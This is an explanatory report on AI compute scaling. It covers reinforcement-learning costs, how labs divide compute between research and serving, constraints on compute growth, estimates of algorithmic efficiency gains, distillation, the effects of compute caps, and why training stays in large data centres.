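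If the 3% figure is even roughly right, developers can make answers much longer before it becomes cheaper to use people instead. Ord's point about running costs then looks much less serious, at least for work where an unreliable answer is easy to check.

Ord's point about training costs holds whatever the slope of the curve. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, a developer can't keep multiplying it by ten at little cost. In September 2025, Epoch AI similarly judged that post-training could not keep growing at its then-current rate for much more than a year. Ord expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027, so rapid progress in 2026 is only weak evidence against his view.

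### Why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5

Reinforcement learning used little compute in its early phase, which explains a good deal about GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, until 2024 most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reasoning methods then let them get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's hypothetical example, a model trained with the new methods, using $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, performs as well as an earlier model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Epoch stresses that the factor of ten is rough and varies between benchmarks.

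According to Epoch, OpenAI didn't have time to apply the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and get a still better result. Each post-training experiment takes more compute on a larger model, and OpenAI would have needed more high-quality training tasks than it had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023.

OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told the news site Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A GPT-5 that continued the old pattern of hundredfold jumps would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, and Josh You thought such a run would need at least 200,000 chips and probably more. OpenAI would have had to commit around half its chips to the run for three months, while also needing them for experiments and for ChatGPT's users.

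Both explanations suggest only a pause in the growth of training runs, so Epoch expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop, and You did not expect a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. GPT-6 has since come out, but the largest run with a public estimate is still Grok 4's, so outsiders can't tell whether Epoch was right.

### How developers divide their compute

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, uses a small part of the compute a developer buys. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

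They found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending. Final runs took 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model whose cost is very uncertain, and it falls to about 12% without that model. These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher.

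Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai both spend much more on experiments than on final runs. They still have to pay to find out what works, even though they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits the idea that companies behind the frontier can skip most experiments and copy what worked, but Z.ai's share does not.

Serving customers is the other large use of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, whereas research had the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. The most recent figures are in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, which Tom's Hardware analyses in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to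 R&D*.

| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | about 40% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 27% | Tom's Hardware |

Free access to Claude accounts for the remainder in the last row. The shares for 2026 are partly the outlet's own estimates, and their "research and training" category includes Anthropic's internal use of Claude. Serving took up to 44% of the company's compute in the first half of 2025, so serving's share fell even as revenue grew fourteenfold. Anthropic says demand exceeded the compute it had, so the smaller share is not evidence of weak demand.

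The labels also hide how much inference research involves. A model runs in much the same way when it attempts problems for reinforcement learning, writes synthetic data or helps Anthropic's engineers as when it answers a customer. An outsider who saw only a chip's workload might struggle to tell whether the chip was serving a product or helping to build the next model.

Total spending on compute has kept rising. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending is growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold a year at Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

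Training runs for the best models grew far more slowly. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Developers may well return to larger runs now that they have more chips and reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. But frontier companies improved their models a great deal in those years by putting most of their new compute into other uses. AI progress can therefore still depend on total compute while depending less on any one large training run.

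## How long compute can keep growing

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2018, and OpenAI's whole fleet of chips grew about as fast in 2024 and 2025. Some sources of this growth have built-in limits, while the others depend on how much money, electricity and hardware developers can get.

### Where the growth came from

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each factor for leading models since 2018:

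| Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Number of chips in the run | 1.69× |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× |
| Length of the run | 1.53× |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17× |

The three factors multiply to only about 3.6 because the data for each come from partly different sets of models. On a logarithmic scale, using more chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. These figures are averages over several years, and current rates may be different, since no run with a public estimate has used more compute than Grok 4 since July 2025.

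The number of chips in a training run depends on how many the developer has and what share it assigns to the run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 1.7 million.

There is no good data series on the share of research compute that goes to final training runs. In 2024 these runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute, so the company could have made its largest run several times bigger without buying more chips, though it can do this only once. Raising the share from 10% to 50% would make the run five times bigger but cut the compute left for experiments by almost half.

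Faster chips are the most dependable source of growth, but a slow one. At 1.41× a year, they alone would take almost seven years to multiply training compute by ten, whereas total training compute has grown tenfold about every 20 months.

### Why runs stop getting longer

A developer can get more compute from the same chips by training for longer, but a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) concluded that runs longer than 14 or 15 months would be outperformed by shorter runs that started later.

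In a simple version of the argument, the developer has a fixed release date and settles on its chips and methods when the run begins. If chips and methods together become g times as productive each year, a run of T years achieves an amount of training proportional to T × g^(−T). This is largest when

T = 1/ln g

Epoch AI now estimates that algorithms improve about 3× a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.35× a year. Together these make g about 4.05, so the best length for a training run is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Starting a month later makes each remaining month of training about 12% more productive. That is worthwhile for a 12-month run, which loses 8% of its training time, but not for a six-month run, which loses 17%.

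Epoch estimates that the length of training runs has grown 1.4× a year since 2020. It expects runs to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and the other factors kept growing at the same pace, training compute would grow about 2.7× a year instead of 4.2×. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

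The limit on run length is fairly soft. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tested the original model and found that past runs fit all but the shortest of its upper bounds, but that the data did not support the theory behind those bounds. Epoch itself now thinks developers can add new chips partway through a run, which weakens one reason for keeping runs short. But faster research would shorten the best run length. If algorithms improved ninefold a year, the formula would put it at less than five months.

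### Lead times

More chips also take longer to get as the orders grow. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI made this argument in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), with rough estimates for each scale of investment:

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
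| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to lead times. Edelman and Ho expect investors to expand in steps and to look at the returns from one step before paying for the next, so longer lead times slow expansion. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute when they wrote, and its spending was growing about 2.2× a year. On that trend, the first trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. With longer lead times, they expect it around 2035.

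Edelman and Ho are confident about the direction of this effect but less sure of its size. They give the extra time for each tenfold increase as a year in one place and eight months in another, and allow that it might be four months. Even a full year per tenfold increase would explain less than two years of the delay, since $1 trillion is about 67 times $15 billion. The rest comes from letting the delays accumulate. Edelman and Ho acknowledge that determined builders can move faster, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI (2025) later found that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less.

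### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Money could run out before construction time does. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, bases this argument on the cost of successive training systems. The table converts his figures to H100 equivalents:

| Year | Training system | H100 equivalents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4's cluster | 7,200 | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | $4–5 billion |
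| 2026 | OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas | 1.1 million | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | if the trend continues | 15 million | $140 billion |

Computing power grows about 3.55× a year in this series, mostly because developers spend more. Nesov considers spending of $140 billion borderline plausible for 2028. The next step, $770 billion in 2030, probably can't happen unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. If spending stops rising, growth falls to the rate at which chips become cheaper, about 1.4× a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years.

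One commenter replied that chip production would keep growing and Nvidia's profit margins would shrink. Nesov accepted that spending might also rise slowly, and the two agreed that growth of about 1.55× a year was roughly plausible. That would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045, though the pace would still be less than half the current one.

**Spending.** Nesov's slowdown requires investment to level off, and by late 2026 it had not. Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, with the largest cloud companies increasing theirs by about 70% a year. If worldwide spending grew that fast for three more years, it would reach 4% to 5% of today's world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by the third quarter of 2026, five of these companies were on course to be spending more on construction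 and equipment than their operations brought in. They can borrow, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. So $140 billion in 2028 looks more plausible than it did when Nesov wrote, but it does not look plausible that spending will keep growing at this rate into the 2030s.

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power at the end of 2025 and forecasts at least ten in 2027. Single sites are growing more slowly than Nesov's trend. His estimate for Abilene was good, since Epoch AI lists the site at 1.0 million H100 equivalents by November 2026. But the largest site it lists for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million, a quarter of what his trend requires for that year. Developers may still announce or enlarge other sites. They could also link several together, so slower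 growth in the largest site need not slow growth in the largest training run.

The evidence on memory and packaging (joining the processor and memory into one unit) is thinner. A reader commenting on Nesov's essay estimated that AI used only 5% to 10% of TSMC's most advanced production capacity, and was taking up spare capacity as fast as manufacturers could supply memory and packaging. Output has nonetheless kept growing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

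Epoch AI finds that the computing power chipmakers add worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6× in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their compute faster than the world total because they started with a small share of it, about 15% to 20% between them at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, which would give them about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as world supply. For the two companies to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year.

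Compute growth therefore seems likely to slow around the end of the decade unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. A fall to 1.4× a year is less likely, because spending would have to stop rising altogether.

### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much this growth would slow if compute grew more slowly.

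Their model has two parts. The time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which take compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β how much harder new ideas become to find. In the long run, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, and F keeps the same shape, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

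Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, under which its compute grows close to trend until about 2028 and then more slowly. The company's models would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, four years later than if compute stayed on trend. If the models had to succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years.

More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the doubling time rose from seven to 14 months, a milestone four doublings away would come 28 months late, and one eight doublings away would come 56 months late.

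Whitfill and colleagues checked the shape of F on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same methods. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both, but showed signs of levelling off at the top. Allowing for this lengthens the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. The estimates are therefore very sensitive to the shape of a curve fitted to two families.

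The weakest assumption is that experiments are the only input to better algorithms. This rules out AI systems speeding up progress by doing research without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues also tested a version that includes human researchers as an input, in which halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But in that version OpenAI's staff grows 1.6× a year, and the number of AI systems doing research could grow far faster.

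Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance a shortage of compute would not prevent such an explosion. METR's finding that AI research assistance caused most of Anthropic's recent speed-up also counts against the assumption that it would. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) takes a middle position, that limits on compute would somewhat slow the growth of time horizons but more investment in algorithms would partly compensate.

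A slowdown in compute growth would also take time to show up in AI progress. One reader of Nesov's essay guessed that if growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to learn how to use the compute they already have.

### Why scarce compute may matter more

AI progress would still depend on compute if compute grew more slowly. The delays in Whitfill and colleagues' model occur because of that dependence. Progress would continue, though, because, as Epoch AI points out, companies with flat budgets could still add chips for years and train new models on the ones they have.

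A company that already has many chips would be harder to catch, because its rivals could not quickly buy as many. The price of renting chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. AI systems that do research would add to the demand, since they also run on chips. According to Epoch AI, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently been doubling roughly every month.

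Scarcity would also give researchers a stronger reason to look for methods that need less compute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in an earlier report that progress would have to rely less on increasing compute and more on better algorithms and specialised systems such as AlphaFold. Developers have since found better algorithms, but they have also bought far more chips.

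## How algorithmic progress lowers the compute a given capability needs

The compute needed to match an existing model falls as methods improve, so a limit on large training runs can only delay the spread of a capability. The faster the requirement falls, the shorter the delay. Researchers mostly agree that it falls quickly, but their central estimates of the factor by which it falls each year differ about twentyfold.

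### The formula

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given capability. If it improves at a steady rate, then

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

- C₀ is the training compute the capability took when a model first reached it.
- t is the number of years since then.
- g is the factor by which the requirement shrinks each year.
- C(t) is the compute the capability takes after t years.

"Algorithmic" is a loose word here. Most estimates of g also pick up the effect of better training data, and some include post-training.

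The time for the requirement to fall from C₀ to a smaller amount C is ln(C₀/C) / ln g. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a government is worried about groups limited to 10²⁴ FLOP. The requirement has to fall a hundredfold to come within their reach, and since ln 100 is about 4.6, this takes about 4.6 / ln g.

| g (yearly factor) | Years to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
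|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 1.1 |

All four values of g come from published estimates. With four years' warning, a government could pass a law and build some defences, but with one year's warning it would need to have most of those defences ready already. The cost of reaching a given capability falls faster than the compute it needs, because chips also get cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute each year, so with a g of 3 the cost would fall about fourfold a year.

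### Estimates from past models

The usual starting point is a g of about 3. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. The estimate comes from fitting a modified version of Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling formula to more than 200 language model test results from that period. In the modified formula, each parameter and each training token counts for more in later models. The 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a factor of between 64 and 1.5 a year.

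This figure covers only pre-training and measures only how well models predict a few standard collections of text. It also assumes that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the 2024 study, concedes that this assumption is false and cites Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for it could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

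Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models, and assumed that

capability = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. If b rises by Δb a year, then g = e^(Δb/k). To find k, they needed models that differ in size but share the same methods, and they had enough data for only three families, all of them Meta's Llama models. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so g comes to e^1.77, or about 6.

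The result depends heavily on those three families. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a g of about 4, while the Llama 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and a g of about 20. A lower k gives a higher g because better methods must account for more of the improvement when compute accounts for less. With statistical error included, g ranges from 1 to 50.

The highest estimates are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 to measure catch-up, which is how fast the least training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Capability is measured by Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, MIRI fitted a line through the models that reached the score with less training compute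 than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted by the author's judgement.

In the main results, the lines range from a twofold fall a year to a 30,000-fold one. The author's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A simpler comparison in the full version of MIRI's post makes the general idea more believable. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, came out about seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better on most tests with roughly a tenth of the training compute, but it is a reasoning model that writes much longer answers, and it costs more to run.

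One critic in the comments on that post raised the same problem with reasoning models, and added that developers may have trained newer models to do well on benchmarks. The critic still predicted that the compute needed for one score would fall about 13-fold over the next year, compared with the author's prediction of 20-fold. The critic thought the benchmark would overstate real progress, but agreed that a factor of 3 is too low for catch-up.

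Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, because a follower knows the goal is possible, can often read how someone else reached it, and can train on the output of existing models. For this reason, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output, from their main 2025 estimate, while MIRI included them.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that one well-known estimate of algorithmic progress in image recognition could change about tenfold depending on the accuracy the models had to reach. Algorithms seem unimportant when the target is low, because early models could soon reach it with a bit more compute, but they seem to account for nearly all the gain when the target is high.

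Epoch AI estimates overall progress at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. A government estimating when a second group could copy an existing model should probably use a rate at least that high. A lower rate makes more sense for a group with no access to a better model's output. None of these estimates accounts for an entirely new method of building AI, which could abruptly reduce the compute needed.

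### Gains that depend on scale

A high rate of algorithmic progress is hard to reconcile with the changes developers have actually made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency had grown 10-fold a year, the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI points out that the two models' designs are too similar to make that easy to believe.

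In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the missing gains by removing one improvement at a time from a small modern language model and measuring how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The gains also overlapped, so the improvements together gave a total gain of only 7.9 times over an older type of network, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual results.

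The older network, the LSTM, processes text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of earlier tokens. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer, introduced in 2017, which compares all the tokens in a passage with one another. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of small sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level.

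The saving grows with compute because the two networks improve at different rates. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls with compute C as C^(−a) for the old method and as C^(−b) for the new one, where b is larger. The saving then grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). If a were four-fifths of b, for example, a hundred times the compute would make the saving about 2.5 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues call such an improvement scale-dependent.

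They extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching to Transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Following Hoffmann's advice on model size instead of Kaplan's cuts it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted cuts it by 2.6. The combined saving is a factor of about 3,360, and the first two changes, whose savings depend on scale, account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the combined factor might be only about 20. Most of the progress measured over a decade could therefore have come from using two ideas at ever larger scales.

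The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly large Transformers that use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so against that baseline the growth rate is zero.

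If this is right, the formula C(t) = C₀ / g^t overstates how quickly small developers can catch up. It holds g constant as the requirement falls, but scale-dependent gains shrink along with the training run. Ho and colleagues had already warned of this in their 2024 study. They extrapolated a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data. They also said they had no compelling evidence that modern methods could let very small models match much larger ones.

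There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on one study. The LSTM experiments used less than about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the results for 2023 extrapolate the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might have made the LSTMs scale better. They ran no experiments on training data and covered innovations only up to 2023, before reasoning models.

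Data may be the largest omission. Epoch AI thinks most of the measured progress could come from better data, as developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and synthetic exercises aimed at the tasks they care about. Better data can explain why models improved during a period when training runs hardly grew, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily do. How much small developers can gain from better data is less clear, since it might also help large models more.

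*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past innovations favoured large training runs, but suggests that researchers may have developed them because compute was growing. Researchers who expected to have ten times as many chips in two years had little reason to look for methods that work best on few chips. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different methods.

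### How the method of measurement changes the answer

The distinction matters most for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. If much of the past gain in efficiency came from larger training runs, efficiency would improve more slowly once compute stopped growing or was capped by law.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the size of this error depends on how companies measure their progress. He illustrates the point with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP, and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and newer algorithms. The company could calculate the gain in two ways:

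- It estimates how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match the 2026 model. If the answer is 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3.
- It trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP, and estimates what the 2025 algorithms would need to match that. If the answer is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is 2.5.

The smaller figure is the better guide to progress with a fixed amount of compute. Using it in the formula above would lengthen the time needed for a hundredfold fall in required compute from about 3.8 years to 5.0. That difference is significant, but much smaller than the gap Gundlach and colleagues found between small and large scales. They compared methods over more than a decade, during which training runs grew enormously, while a company that compares this year's algorithms with last year's includes only one year of growth.

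Davidson concludes that scale-dependence makes an intelligence explosion somewhat less likely, but probably not by much. This conclusion depends on his guess that AI companies measure their progress over short periods. He wants them to publish the figures that would settle the question. Until they do, outsiders can't tell how much of a company's reported "10-fold a year" efficiency improvement would continue if its compute stopped growing.

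### Who gains from cheaper training

Falling compute requirements help large developers as well as small ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of rising compute efficiency. Through the access effect, a given level of performance takes less investment each year, so more people can afford it. Through the performance effect, all developers, including the largest, get better performance from a given investment each year.

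In one case, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better algorithms and cheaper chips together cut the cost 200-fold in four years, or nearly fourfold a year. By 2021, a student could have paid for a result that had recently been a project for a funded laboratory, but anyone with $1,000 to spend could train a much better model.

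If one developer can use 10²⁷ FLOP, another can use only 10²⁵, and methods improve 10-fold a year for both, the smaller developer can match the larger one's original model after two years. By then the larger one can train a model that would have taken 10²⁹ FLOP with the old methods, so it is still two years ahead and has 100 times the compute. In general, the smaller developer's delay in years is ln(R)/ln(g), where R is the ratio of the larger compute budget to the smaller and g is the factor by which methods improve each year. Faster progress shortens the delay, but the smaller developer needs more compute to eliminate it.

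Several things could change this picture:

- The largest developers have increased their spending faster than others, which widens the gap.
- They may keep their best methods secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that this could slow smaller developers substantially, although they would still catch up eventually as long as some progress was shared.
- Scale-dependent improvements help whoever has more compute.
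- Some tasks have a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader has almost no room left to improve, and everyone else can catch up.

The delay before a dangerous capability spreads is useful partly because leading developers could use their better models for defence, as Pilz and colleagues point out. For instance, they could find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. This works less well where attack is much easier than defence. For example, a developer with a better model can't necessarily protect people from a pathogen that someone designed with a weaker one.

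### Distillation and open-weight models

Distillation speeds up the spread of capabilities. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it was distilled from, with about 3% of that model's training compute. Estimates of training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation appears in the data as a big gain in efficiency. Followers do save compute this way, but distillation can't by itself take a developer beyond the best existing model, because somebody has to train that model first.

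For a regulator, this is more encouraging than an equally large improvement in basic methods. A company can restrict who uses its model and how much output they collect, though users with many accounts may get around the limits. If it publishes the weights, it gives up that control, and anyone with suitable hardware can use the model to train other models.

Open-weight models have followed the frontier closely at times. DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI first released a version of o1. Epoch AI thinks rapid progress in methods makes this short gap less surprising, especially if DeepSeek also used a lot of distillation.

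MIRI's data include a more extreme case. Grok 4 scored at least 65 on the Intelligence Index when it came out in July 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model, passed the same score at the end of September, less than three months later. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for the DeepSeek model, less than a hundredth as much.

That rate is an unreliable guide to the normal pace. xAI may have used far more compute than it needed, and the estimate for Grok 4 includes a lot of reinforcement learning, while MIRI's figures for most models cover only pre-training. The comparison also leaves out closed models with no reliable compute estimate, some of which may have reached the score earlier. Yearly rates calculated from such short intervals are also unrealistic. A month after Grok 4, GPT-5 performed about as well with a fifth of the compute, which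 would mean a 240-million-fold improvement if it continued for a year.

Still, these cases are hard to reconcile with the slow end of the estimates. A developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute should take about two years to catch up if g is 3, and ten months if g is 16. Open-weight developers have sometimes taken less than six months. On this evidence, a regulator who assumed that a large training run gives a head start of several years would often be wrong.

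### How much compute it takes to find new algorithms

Government limits on compute might also slow the search for better methods, since researchers need compute to run experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this on 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

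Many of the 36 methods took very little compute to develop. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the methods used a negligible amount, often because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be checked without a full training run. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory among many chips, used hardly any FLOP but was tested on machines with a combined speed nearly 600 times that of the machine used for the Transformer.

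Barnett then worked out which innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to the capacity of eight Nvidia H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of them. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival states, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

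But the requirements are growing. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, the total rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might begin to have an effect. Barnett also counted only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts, later tests at larger scales, and most of what happens inside companies like OpenAI. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully.

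Gundlach and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Barnett counts each idea equally, while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much compute the ideas save. By Barnett's count, the Transformer took little compute to develop, and researchers could have invented it under a strict compute cap. But most of its benefit appears only in training runs too large for the cap.

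Researchers without large training runs can still produce ideas, but they have more trouble telling which ones are worth pursuing. An idea that looks modest in a small experiment may be very valuable at scale, and they might fail to notice how good it is. The reverse also happens. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale.

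Limiting research while leaving compute alone looks no easier. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale-dependence as moderate evidence that such limits would not work, because a developer with a growing supply of chips would keep getting larger gains from methods that everyone already knows.

A cap on compute would probably slow progress at the frontier more than research as a whole, and some ideas found during the cap would go unused until it ended. Barnett thinks strong caps could also push researchers towards methods that need less compute both to develop and to use. A limit on large training runs is least effective at controlling those methods.

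## Whether training has to happen in large data centres

Developers keep the chips for a training run close together because exchanging data over long distances is slow. A rich company can overcome this by building faster links, and researchers have found ways to train with far less communication.

### Why developers keep chips together

The simplest way to divide up a training run is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch of data. The group uses its part to calculate a gradient, which is a proposed adjustment to every weight. The groups then average their gradients and make the same adjustment to every copy before starting the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips in a large run update each other several times a second.

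A gradient contains a number for every weight, so machines training a large model together have to exchange a lot of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits a second would take roughly 5,000 years. Each exchange of gradients would take about eight days, and the model needed about 235,000 of them.

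Distance also adds a delay that more bandwidth can't remove, because a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre. And since every group of chips waits for all the others, one broken or slow chip can hold up the entire run.

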